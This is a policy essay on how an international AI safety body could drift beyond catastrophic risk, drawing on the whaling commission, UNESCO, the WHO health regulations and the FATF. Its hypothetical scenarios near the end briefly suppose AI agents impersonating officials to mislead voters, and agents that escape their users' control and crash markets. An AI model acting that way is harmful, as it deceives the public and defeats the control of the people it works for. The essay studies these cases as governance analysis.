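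The supporters also worded the ban as limits of zero, which ensured that the whalers would need three-quarters of the votes to set any other number. That voting rule, which had protected whaling for decades, has kept the ban in place ever since.

Norway and Japan objected that the treaty required decisions to rest on scientific findings, and that the commission's scientists hadn't recommended a total ban. The treaty's drafters had expected there to be a whaling industry. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes the commission as a "whaling club" that the environmental movement "hijacked" and turned into a protectionist body.

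However, the commission's subject was whales both before and after the vote, and it had always had the power to set catch limits. The new majority used that power for the opposite purpose. It later stretched the subject a little by taking up pollution and other threats to whales and passing resolutions on porpoises and other small species, which some members say are outside the commission's competence. But none of this resembles a move into a field like political speech.

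For an AI body limited to catastrophic risk, the closest equivalent would be a new majority that raised the limit on training runs until it restricted no one, or lowered it until ordinary chatbots became illegal. The whaling case is strong evidence that founders can lose control of a body's purpose to a new majority, but weaker evidence that newcomers can extend its work to a new subject, because they would need a power the founding text doesn't grant.

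### Recruitment and aid

Both sides in the whaling dispute recruited new members to the International Whaling Commission. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) describes how anti-whaling states joined to shift the commission's median voter and pro-whaling governments later brought in members of their own. In Sea Shepherd's *Greenpeace refuses to help pro whale nations*, an activist who calls himself a co-founder of Greenpeace writes that in the 1970s the group supported subsidizing countries that would vote for conservation, and he sees nothing wrong with it.

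Japan had far more money to spend. Eldar (2008), in *Vote-Trading in International Institutions*, cites a report that Japan spent about \$160 million on the fisheries of six Caribbean countries between 1987 and 2001. The pro-whaling bloc grew from nine members in 2000 to about half the commission in 2006. Shortly before that year's meeting, The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* reported that Guatemala, Cambodia and the Marshall Islands were joining on Japan's side, and predicted a majority of 37 to 30.

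The whaling commission's members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the whaling ban "no longer necessary". Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a press release from a coalition of anti-whaling groups, blamed Denmark for the result. The declaration did not change catch limits, because Japan's side was still far short of the three-quarters majority needed to do that. The Independent had warned that a simple majority could end the commission's conservation work and introduce secret ballots, but Japan's side lost the vote on secret ballots at the same meeting.

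The pro-whaling bloc's growth and Japan's generous aid don't prove that Japan bought votes, since it might have given aid to countries that already agreed with it. Dippel's study is the best attempt to tell these two explanations apart. It follows the same countries over time and compares how their aid from Japan changed when they joined the bloc with how their aid from the United States, Britain and France changed.

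Japanese aid rose by about \$9 per person in the year after a country joined the bloc and by another \$9 the following year, then stayed at that level. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by similar amounts. But that fall began before the countries changed sides, so it may have been a reason for joining Japan as well as a punishment for it. Japan's increase came only afterwards, so it looks much more like a reward. Dippel is clear that the study relies on a correlation between aid and votes, not on anything like an experiment.

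At \$18 per person, a country of 100,000 people would get \$1.8 million a year. A country of ten million would get \$180 million, and the donor would still gain only one vote. Dippel's figure is an average, so it doesn't show what a particular country's vote would cost. Still, recruitment is cheap when small countries get the same vote as large ones, and a country with no frontier AI developer might sell its vote on AI rules as readily as landlocked Mongolia took a position on whaling.

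Recruits can also change sides. In 1982 St Lucia was one of the fiercest critics of whaling, and its delegate compared killing sperm whales to "casting Rodin statues into dinner plates". By the late 1990s it was voting with Japan on everything. In 2024, when asked about a bargain with Japan, Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner pointed to more than \$200 million of Japanese support over two decades and replied "Is that wrong?", according to Presseportal's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*.

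Eldar thinks the answer isn't obvious, because under the treaty members must judge what is good for whales and for the industry, and vote-trading does harm only if it leads to worse decisions than they would have made without it. Since the text allows sustainable whaling, Japan could say that its recruits were moving the commission back towards its founding purpose. This should be little comfort to the founders of an AI body, because a treaty's text can't settle a dispute when both sides can claim to be faithful to it.

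### Objecting and leaving

The whaling treaty lets a member escape a new rule by filing an objection before a deadline. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all did so in 1982. The right gave them limited protection, because under American law countries that undermined the commission stood to lose at least half their fishing allocation in US waters. Japan later withdrew its objection under that pressure and continued whaling under an exception for scientific research.

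Norway kept its objection to the ban on commercial whaling and has hunted commercially since 1993, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling*. Iceland left the commission and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban, which members accepted by a single vote, according to Scoop's *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission*. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

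Japan's exit didn't end the stalemate. At the autumn 2026 meeting in Hobart, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports that conservation groups see some African and Caribbean members as still representing Japan's interests. But those members can't restore commercial whaling either. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that a resolution led by Antigua and Barbuda to reopen the question was dropped on the last day.

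### UNESCO and the news

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is the case nearest to content regulation. Its 1945 constitution requires it to promote the free flow of ideas "by word and image". The constitution took effect in 1946, once 20 states had ratified it. By the early 1980s UNESCO had about 160 members, many of which had been colonies when it began. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions.

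In the 1970s the newer members began to press for a New World Information and Communication Order, and their complaint was fair. Four Western agencies (the Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied most of the world's international news. A newspaper in Lagos often got its news of Nairobi through London or Paris, and foreign readers heard about both places mainly when there was a coup or a famine. Rich countries also had the transmitters, the satellites and many of the best radio frequencies. Supporters of the new order wanted training, equipment, cheaper transmission and news agencies of their own, and many of them did not want to censor anyone.

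Some governments wanted more. A draft declaration with strong Soviet backing, which reached UNESCO's 1976 conference in Nairobi, would have made states responsible for the international activities of all the mass media under their jurisdiction. That responsibility would have given governments a strong reason to control what their media published abroad. Western delegations fought the clause, and the conference postponed the draft. In 1978 members adopted a nonbinding version by consensus, without the clause.

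UNESCO had asked a commission under the Irish politician Seán MacBride to study the whole question. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, criticised the concentration of the news business, but also condemned censorship and declined to recommend licences for journalists. Later that year UNESCO's members set up a programme to fund communications in poorer countries and passed a resolution on principles for the new order, which listed press freedom alongside the removal of imbalances. In 1981 a meeting in Paris discussed a scheme to protect journalists, partly through identity cards. Western press groups saw this as a form of licensing, and the scheme was never adopted.

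The United States left at the end of 1984, taking a quarter of the budget with it, and Britain left a year later. The information order was one of several reasons. The Reagan administration also complained about spending, poor management and a general hostility to free markets. In 1989, under a new director-general, UNESCO adopted a communication strategy that returned to the free flow of information. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003. (Washington has since left and returned once more, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.)

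Mass communication was in UNESCO's constitution from the start, so this too was a change of purpose within an existing subject. The change never gave UNESCO binding power over any newspaper. The majority could probably have passed harsher language in 1978, but it preferred a text that Western governments would accept, presumably because a declaration they rejected would not have affected Western news agencies.

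An AI body might have less reason to hold back than UNESCO, which had nothing to withhold from Reuters, because it could refuse to approve a developer's training runs. If a new majority gained control of those approvals, it could use them to enforce a speech rule without persuading the developer's government that the rule was a good idea, at least until that government threatened to leave.

### Which states would want a content mandate

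In Western usage, cybersecurity mostly means protecting computers, networks and data. Official Russian and Chinese texts use "information security" more broadly, to include protecting a society from information itself.

In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia and China, signed an agreement whose list of threats includes the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct under which states would cooperate in curbing information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". Russia's 2016 information security doctrine treats foreign pressure that erodes traditional values, especially among the young, as a threat. A government with these views could ask an AI safety body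 to act on persuasive chatbots and believe that the request fell within the body's mandate.

The language makes this easier, because the Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* each cover both "safety" and "security". English speakers who work on AI often use "safety" for accidents and loss of control and "security" for attacks. Writers in Chinese have to mark that distinction another way or leave it out.

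China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, shows how much *anquan*, the word translated as "safety" in its title, can cover. The risks it lists include misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but also false news and AI-made content that interferes in other countries' internal affairs. A second version, published a year later, gave more attention to loss of control. Another Chinese document, from February 2024, sets basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires providers to test for them. An evaluator who had learned the job from that list would naturally include political content in a safety test, because *anquan* already covers it.

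This could matter in a treaty, because official texts in different languages normally carry equal weight. A clause that gives a body authority over "AI safety" would also give it authority over AI *anquan*. Lawyers are supposed to look for a meaning that reconciles the versions, but a majority that wanted the wider meaning would have a respectable argument for it. Founders can avoid most of the problem by listing the harms they mean instead of relying on the word "safety".

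The Chinese frameworks appear to reflect genuine concern about weapons and runaway systems as well as an interest in censorship, and that concern gives other governments something to negotiate about. Beijing and Moscow insist on sovereignty over what people read and say at home, so neither is likely to want foreign officials ruling on its own models' political answers. They are more likely to seek a duty on other countries to stop hostile content at the source, along with international approval for the controls they already have.

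The closest recent test went fairly well for opponents of content rules. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed and most Western governments opposed. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the proposal at that stage. Russia's draft included offences such as extremism and incitement to subversion, but Russia did not have enough votes to get them into the treaty that the Assembly adopted in December 2024. The treaty does criminalize child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

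WAICO's members are the most obvious candidates for a voting bloc. The organization is open to all sovereign states, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Its 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Iran and Vietnam among the later signatories. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says WAICO will guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", where "safe" presumably translates *anquan*.

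China's AI alliance had 38 members by mid-August. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that the American government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they couldn't belong to both camps. So China and the United States are already recruiting countries, though for rival groups and not yet for votes in a shared body.

Thirty-eight is more than the 28 recruits needed under the three-quarters rule in the example. But those 28 had to vote together every time, and it's hard to see Brazil and Iran agreeing on what a chatbot may say about a government. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, one contributor warns that WAICO will normalize an alternative to rights-based AI governance, but another doubts that WAICO is best understood as a way to set norms. Asia Society's *Reporting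 Back from WAIC 2026* calls it an "infrastructure-and-capacity initiative" for poorer countries. If WAICO's members did vote together in some other AI body, they would more likely ask for access to chips than for censorship.

Some demand for content rules would also come from states that are not authoritarian. The EU requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. Singapore, which signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, lets ministers order corrections to online falsehoods. Governments like these might want international help with AI-made lies for reasons that many voters would share. They could vote with Moscow for a phrase such as "information integrity" without agreeing on which lies matter, and leave the staff to decide what the phrase means. Such a coalition seems more plausible than a purely authoritarian one.

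### Vetoes, weighted votes and the threat to leave

Recruiting new members cannot overcome a veto, however many join. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China each have a veto in practice, but in the web version, which has a fifteen-member council and majority voting, they generally don't. A veto protects its holder, and protects other countries only where their interests overlap with the holder's. It can also block the repeal of a rule. If a content rule passed at a time when the United States didn't object, a later American government that opposed the rule would need China's consent to remove it.

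Weighted voting makes it harder to change a majority by recruiting new members, and it can give a single state a veto in practice even if the rules don't grant one. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on economic size, the biggest decisions need 85 percent of the vote and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block them alone. For the earlier example of 20 founders, 12 of them opposed, the table shows how many like-minded recruits the other eight would need under different conditions.

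| Condition | Three-quarters | Two-thirds | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one vote | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Founders have ten votes each, newcomers one | 280 | 160 | 41 |
| Everyone has one vote, but three opponents have left | 19 | 10 | 2 |

The UN has 193 members, so at most 173 could be recruits. With weighted votes, the recruits could not meet the three-quarters rule and would find the two-thirds rule almost impossible to meet. But countries without chips have little reason to join a body in which they will always be outvoted, and the founders may need them as members. Weighting also offers no protection if founders change their own minds.

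As the last row shows, when a three-quarters majority is required, the other side needs three fewer recruits for each opponent that leaves. A state that leaves in protest escapes the new rule but makes it easier for the remaining states to pass.

Most countries can do little to restrain a body by leaving it, and under an agreement like MIRI's they would also lose access to chips. A great power's departure has much more effect. UNESCO could survive without the United States, though on a far smaller budget, and it still changed course within five years. An AI body that lost the United States or China would lose inspectors' access to many of the data centres it most needed to watch. Other members would know this before they voted, just as the anti-whaling countries knew the risk of losing the whaling countries in 1982, when they accepted a delay to their ban during which several thousand more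 whales were killed.

A government that left would give up protection against a catastrophe, so it could credibly threaten to leave over a binding rule on political speech but hardly over a research programme or a declaration. Research programmes and declarations are also the steps that a simple majority could take with five recruits.

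## Amendments made after a crisis

Recruiting a new majority takes years, but a disaster can change within days how the existing members vote. Governments that had insisted on a narrow body may amend its founding text because their voters want action and no other institution is ready to act.

Amendments made after a crisis usually follow the same sequence. A shock exposes a problem that the rules don't cover. Officials bring out proposals they had already written, sometimes for quite different reasons, because nobody can draft much from scratch in a crisis. The members negotiate against a deadline and adopt a change with no expiry date, which stays in force after the emergency is over.

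Two institutions have changed their rules or mandate after a crisis more than once. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, binding rules on the international spread of disease, have a formal amendment procedure, and states revised them after SARS and again after Covid-19. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering without a treaty, and its members added terrorist financing to its mandate within weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

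### Why opt-out amendments are fast

Ratification often requires a vote in parliament, whereas an opt-out amendment binds any member that does not opt out by the deadline. Most governments have no strong opinion on most amendments, so the default often determines whether they are bound.

Suppose a body has 100 member states. Thirty support an amendment strongly enough to ratify it, 10 oppose it strongly enough to opt out, and 60 are too busy with other matters to do either. If the amendment binds every state that doesn't opt out, it binds 90. If it binds only the states that ratify it, it binds 30, and if it also needs 60 ratifications to take effect, it binds none.

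The WHO's founders deliberately chose a fast way to make rules. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, explain that the WHO's constitution lets its assembly of members adopt regulations on certain subjects that bind every member that doesn't opt out. The drafters of the first regulations, in 1951, wanted to keep up with advances in medicine and transport and to avoid the "cumbrous procedure of special international conferences and ratifications". Anyone drafting rules for AI would have at least as good a reason to want a fast procedure. The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, points out that the Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs ratification.

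Ratification can be quick. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it came into force in October because it needed the consent of only three states. But such a convention binds only the states that join it.

A plenary, a meeting of all the members, can act even faster because its decisions don't need domestic approval. These decisions often aren't legally binding, but the task force's history suggests that this matters less than one might expect.

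After Covid-19, WHO members changed the amendment procedure before anything else. The United States proposed a broad set of amendments in January 2022, but in May the members could agree only to shorten the timetable. States would have ten months instead of 18 to reject a future amendment, which would take effect after 12 months instead of 24. The new timetable came into force on 31 May 2024, the day before members adopted a much larger package of amendments.

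This was easy to miss, even for specialists. KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a briefing published that June by an American health policy organization, listed the period for registering reservations as 18 months from approval. A government that waited until the end of that period would have missed the real deadline, 19 July 2025, by more than four months.

### From a list of diseases to any hazard

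Phelan and Gostin recount that the regulations began in 1951 with a closed list of diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. Members dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, and smallpox in 1981 after its eradication, which left three diseases. In 1995 they called for a revision because air travel was growing and new threats kept appearing, but they didn't complete it for ten years.

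SARS, which appeared in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people, ended the delay. It wasn't on the list. The 2005 revision replaced the list with a general category, the "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The revised rules define disease as any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source", so a chemical leak or a radiation accident can qualify. The WHO's director-general decides whether an event meets the definition, after hearing from an expert committee.

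The SARS outbreak is a good argument against a closed list of AI harms like the one in California's law. A list makes a body's limits clear, but the next disaster may not be on it, and the members would then write its replacement in a hurry. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations kept the rules focused on the spread of disease and did not extend them to speech or markets. But it replaced a question that a laboratory can answer, such as whether a patient has cholera, with the question of whether an event is "extraordinary", which needs judgement. An AI body that moved from named harms to "extraordinary AI events" would have to make that judgement about matters much more disputed than illness.

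### What the 2024 amendments added

The revision after Covid-19 was more contentious. States submitted more than 300 proposed amendments, and a committee of experts had only four months to review them. Negotiations began in November 2022 and nearly failed before the assembly adopted a package on 1 June 2024, the last day of its annual meeting. The director-general had declared the Covid-19 emergency over a year earlier, in May 2023.

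Most of the proposals were dropped during the delay. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) found that the final package was milder than the draft under negotiation that spring, and that most of its new mechanisms were soft, consultative or voluntary.

The provision on content is seven words long. Annex 1 lists the capacities that every state must develop and maintain, including laboratory tests and the delivery of supplies. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the amendments added "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation" to this list. The regulations don't define misinformation or disinformation, or explain what "addressing" them involves. A health ministry could meet the duty by answering rumours on the radio, but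 a government that wanted to jail people for false statements about a disease could also cite it. However, Article 3 requires states to apply the regulations with full respect for human rights.

The economic provisions are longer. Berman and Sharma note that the 2005 regulations didn't cover access to medicines. Under the amended Article 13, once the director-general has declared an emergency, the WHO must facilitate "timely and equitable access" to vaccines, tests, protective equipment and other relevant products, and must work to remove barriers to it. The director-general must publish assessments of whether these products are available and affordable. If states ask, the WHO must also help them expand production and spread it across more regions. Poorer states also wanted a new fund, but the United States and other wealthy countries resisted, according to Think Global Health. The members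 settled for a "Coordinating Financial Mechanism" to look for money and help states apply for it.

These provisions give duties to states and tasks to the WHO, but hardly any power over anyone:

| Subject | What states must do | What the WHO must or may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Build the capacity to address it, normally within five years | Publish guidelines and help states that ask | The WHO can't order anyone to remove or publish anything |
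| Health products | Cooperate, encourage companies to help, and share relevant terms of their own research agreements | Assess supply, work to remove barriers, support new production | States' duties depend on their laws and resources; the WHO can't set prices or direct a company |
| Pandemic emergency, a new and higher level of alert | Consider the WHO's recommendations | The director-general may declare one and recommend measures | The recommendations don't bind states |
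| Money | Maintain or increase domestic funding where resources allow | Help find and coordinate funding | No new fund |

The resolution that adopted the amendments, the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), keeps the older definition of recommendations as "non-binding advice" and the principle that states have a sovereign right to make their own health laws. According to KFF, the WHO has no means of enforcing the regulations inside a country.

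The amendments changed the regulations' subject only slightly on content, because governments have always had to tell people about outbreaks. The change was larger on the economy. Access to vaccines has a health purpose, since an outbreak that one country can't control will spread to others. But a rule about equitable access also governs who gets a scarce product, and the regulations had no such rule before 2024. This was a new field for the regulations, which are about containing disease, but not for the WHO, whose constitution covers health in general.

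The amendments may also have made later ones easier. The WHO's constitution allows opt-out regulations on "procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease". Experts reviewing the proposals had noted that access to products might fall outside the regulations' scope. Phelan and Gostin argue that the members settled this by adopting the provisions, and that the power to make regulations is therefore broad. They aren't neutral, because Gostin was on the review committee, Phelan represented a research centre in the talks, and both want the power to be broad. But their legal argument seems right, and it should worry anyone who wants an AI body to stay narrow, because a drafting compromise at the end of a long negotiation can become a precedent for what the members may regulate next.

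### The American rejection

On 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the United States rejected all the 2024 amendments. In a joint statement, they objected that the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, used vague terms such as solidarity, and could stifle scientific debate by encouraging governments to control health information. They also objected to the WHO's role in promoting "equitable access". The United States was already leaving the WHO, but the amendments would have bound it anyway unless it rejected them.

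In a second release, HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), Kennedy warned of "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". The release also claimed that the amended regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. That is false, according to experts interviewed for FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). The joint statement's claim that the amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents also seems to conflict with the text, which allows either digital or non-digital documents.

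The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied within days. Cullinan (2025), in *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on ‘Inaccuracies’*, quotes him as saying that the organization "has never had the power to mandate lockdowns" and that the amendments "are not about empowering WHO". He pointed out that the United States had helped negotiate them and joined the consensus to adopt them. He also defended risk communication as essential to any emergency response because people need timely information.

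Tedros was right about lockdowns, but his claim that the amendments weren't about empowering the WHO was too strong. The amendments gave the organization new tasks in the supply of medicines and let its director-general declare a new kind of emergency. Once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, the same declaration will also trigger duties under that treaty. Kennedy and Rubio reasonably objected to vague wording about disinformation and equity, but they linked this objection to a power that the WHO doesn't have.

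Switzerland shared the concern about speech but objected more narrowly. It accepted the amendments with a reservation to the wording on misinformation and disinformation, citing its constitution's guarantees of free expression. A state can object to one phrase about content and still accept the rest of the package, at least where the rules permit reservations.

### The position in 2026

The 2024 amendments entered into force for most states on 19 September 2025. Eleven of almost 200 parties rejected them. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. The other seven, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they needed approval at home first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Britain reviewed the amendments within the ten months and accepted them all, according to a UK parliamentary written answer. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had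 rejected the shorter timetable, so their default date was a year later, in September 2026.

The seven provisional rejections show how a state can protect itself from an opt-out rule. If domestic law forbids a government to accept new international duties without parliament's approval, the government must reject any amendment that parliament hasn't considered in time. For that state, the opt-out amendment works almost like one that needs ratification. A country could pass such a law on the day it joined an AI body, without needing the other members' agreement.

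A new committee of all the states that accept the regulations was due to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The amendments allow it only to advise and assist. Under its draft terms of reference, its work will include several listed areas but "not be limited to" them. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, a note for the Third World Network, complain that the drafts would weaken states' oversight of the WHO's staff. The open-ended phrase is a much smaller matter than a new treaty duty, but it was in the draft before the committee had met. The assembly will review how the amended regulations are working in 2027, which gives members an obvious occasion to propose more changes.

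### A task force without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force has no treaty, so it has been able to widen its remit several times without amending one. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it with 16 members at their Paris summit in July 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers, and in 1996 it extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes.

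After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the G7 finance ministers called for action on terrorist finance. The Financial Action Task Force met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, seven weeks after the attacks, and adopted eight special recommendations on the subject. It could draw on existing work, including a UN treaty against the financing of terrorism that had been open for signature since January 2000. Only four states had ratified the treaty by the time of the attacks, and it didn't come into force until April 2002. The task force's recommendations, which told countries to ratify the treaty, didn't need ratification themselves.

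The members decide by consensus, so any one of them could probably have stopped this, but none wanted to. A veto protects a narrow mandate only if some member is willing to use it, and few governments would have wanted to defend a narrow reading of "money laundering" in October 2001.

Later changes came more slowly. The task force took on the financing of weapons proliferation in 2008, after UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and added a recommendation on it in 2012. In 2018 it extended its standards to virtual assets such as bitcoin, and it published detailed rules the next year. For each new subject, it used the same basic method of making banks and similar companies identify their customers and report suspicious payments. People bring new problems to a body whose method might solve them, and they would do the same with an AI body's evaluators.

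The task force's mandate used to run for fixed terms, which might have limited its expansion. But each renewal was also a chance to add work, and in 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended.

The task force's recommendations don't legally bind anyone, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them. It assesses countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, and banks treat customers in listed countries as riskier. Even a government that isn't a member and had no say in the recommendations can therefore face real consequences for ignoring them.

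Some of the harm fell on charities. One of the special recommendations of 2001 described non-profit organizations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and called for countries to review their laws. Banks delayed charities' transfers or closed their accounts, especially those of groups working in war zones. Some governments used the standard to justify restrictions on organizations they disliked. In December 2020, for example, Türkiye passed a law that was officially about the financing of weapons of mass destruction but also let the interior minister suspend officials of civic associations who faced terrorism charges.

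After years of lobbying by non-profit groups, the task force in 2016 dropped the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable and told countries to focus on the organizations actually at risk. It revised the standard again in 2023 to discourage measures that disrupt legitimate charities. It also pressed Türkiye to supervise non-profits according to risk. The task force does correct mistakes, but it took almost 15 years to remove wording it had adopted in seven weeks.

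This is stronger evidence of drift than the health regulations provide, because the task force's subject changed and a standard without legal force affected countries outside the membership in practice. But the task force's members acted openly, and its work on terrorist finance was probably valuable. The damage to charities came largely from one poorly supported generalization that the members adopted hastily and others then applied.

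### An influence campaign reaches the AI body

In 2026 AI agents entered outside organizations' computer systems in several incidents, and these shocks prompted calls for new institutions.

Imagine that a catastrophe-only body has existed for five years. Most governments have let their own AI testing teams shrink because they share the body's, so its evaluators are the only people outside the companies who can examine a frontier model closely. Under the founding text, amendments bind every member that does not opt out within ten months. Three days before elections in four countries, AI agents imitating the voices of local officials phone millions of voters and tell them that their polling stations have moved. A court annuls one of the elections, but nobody dies, and the incident falls outside the body's mandate.

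Within days, the four governments ask the evaluators which model the agents used and whether its developer could have prevented the calls. The director would almost certainly agree to help, because doing so needs no amendment and resembles the technical help that the WHO already gives states on request, and because refusing would look negligent. The evaluators would then write a report on election interference and would know more about it than anyone else.

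The members hold a special plenary about six weeks later. Several governments bring drafts they wrote long before the calls, some aimed at impersonation and others at political criticism in general. The task force's example suggests that the plenary would agree on something, probably a recommendation that developers test for mass deception and that governments build the capacity to "address" it. Such vague wording, like the phrase "information integrity", would let governments with different aims vote together.

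In 2001, however, nearly every member of the task force regarded al-Qaeda as an enemy, and the lack of a shared enemy could stop the process here. A campaign against an election may have a government behind it, possibly a member of the body, and some parties in the affected countries will have gained from it. If the evidence points to a member, that member will dispute the evaluators' findings and oppose any recommendation based on them. The members would unite much more easily against a criminal gang.

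If the plenary does agree and some members propose a binding amendment, negotiators would probably spend about two years on it and drop the strongest proposals, as happened with the health regulations. A power to make developers block certain political content would probably fail, but a duty on governments to develop the capacity to address AI-made falsehoods about elections could well survive, with an accompanying sentence about human rights.

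The opt-out stage would probably split the membership. An American government would have strong constitutional and political reasons to reject the amendment. If most frontier developers were still American, the amendment would then have little direct effect on their models' output in the United States. But it would bind most other members by default, and their governments could cite it when passing their own laws. As with the charities, the main harm could come from national governments using an international standard as a pretext, in this case for regulating content, even if the body itself never ordered a company to remove anything.

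National authorities might also deal with the problem before the body does. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a coordinated online campaign, and the European Commission opened a case against TikTok under existing EU law. Neither the court nor the Commission needed a new international power. The AI body would have the greatest advantage where the central question was technical, such as which model made the calls, and no national authority could get an answer from the developer.

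### A market crash caused by AI agents

A market crash would take a different course, because finance already has many regulators. Trading agents at dozens of firms, most built on the same model, could misread a false report and all sell at once, causing share prices to fall by 15 percent in an hour and a large broker to fail.

The request for technical help would pass as easily as in the election case. The next step would be more likely to stall or move to another body, because finance ministries and central banks would have their own proposals ready and would be reluctant to give an AI safety agency any authority over their markets. On 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in which American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. About five weeks later, US regulators approved new trading pauses for individual shares. After the much larger crisis of 2008, the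 leading economies turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation.

They would still need the evaluators. The most likely compromise is a joint programme in which the AI body tests trading agents, and financial regulators then decide what to do with the results. That would widen the body's work but not its binding powers. The task force's history suggests that such a programme could become permanent very quickly, and that regulators and banks might soon treat a poor test result as a ban.

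A sensible safety measure could introduce economic regulation. If agents built on one model make 60 percent of all trades, a single flaw in that model can cause a crash, so the evaluators might recommend that no model account for more than 20 percent. The cap would serve a real safety purpose, but it would also limit market share. If total trading stayed the same, the largest developer would lose two-thirds of this business, and its competitors would have good reason to defend the cap long after a better safeguard was available.

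Members might not need an amendment for any of this if the agents had also escaped their users' control and the founding text copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. Unlike New York's definition, California's doesn't exclude share-price losses.

### Slowing the sequence down

Founders could split amendments the same way as definitions, so that technical changes bind members unless they opt out, while any new subject requires ratification. Waiting for ratification would do little harm in a real emergency, since members could still give advice or share information while their parliaments decide. This rule would have been hard to apply to the health regulations, because governments disagreed about whether access to medicines was a new subject. The founding text would therefore also have to name someone to settle such disputes.

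An expiry date would deal more directly with changes that outlive the emergency. Under the health regulations, the director-general's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed, and they can't continue past the second annual assembly after the declaration. Amendments that states adopt in response to an emergency have no such limit. An AI body could make every amendment adopted within, say, two years of a major incident lapse after five years unless the members ratified it. Supporters would then have to defend the amendment again after the fear had faded, though the task force's repeated renewals suggest that members often extend measures without much thought.

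Founders could also require the body to refer problems outside its remit to other organizations. An amended article of the health regulations requires the WHO to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency immediately when a report of a health threat falls within that agency's field. A similar clause could require the AI body to send the evaluators' findings about a crash to financial regulators and bar it from making its own rules in response. The clause would be less useful after an influence campaign, because no international organization has clear authority over election lies, and many states would not want one to have it.

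## Drift without any amendment: staff, guidance and new political direction

An amendment or a new voting majority leaves a record that parliaments can check. A body's work can also change without any change to its founding text, because its staff start a research programme or a government sends it a new director with new instructions.

The AI institutes that governments have created since 2023 are the most direct evidence for both routes, because they do much of the testing that a catastrophe-only body would exist to do. They are easy to change. The British institute, the American one and the network linking them took four new names between them in under two years.

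### Who controls the experts

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international organizations have authority of their own, partly because of their expertise. Governments defer to the staff's account of what a problem is, and that account determines who must act. One of their cases is the International Monetary Fund, which states founded partly to help countries temporarily short of foreign currency. The Fund's economists built models that traced such shortages to government spending and bank credit at home. The Fund then began attaching conditions about national budgets to its loans, although states had regarded those budgets as their own business. The economists' belief in their models was enough to bring this about, whether or not they wanted power.

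If evaluators concluded that a dangerous AI would work mainly by persuading people, they could come to treat political argument as a safety matter. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, started by protecting election computers and, by similar reasoning, later forwarded reports of false election posts to social-media companies.

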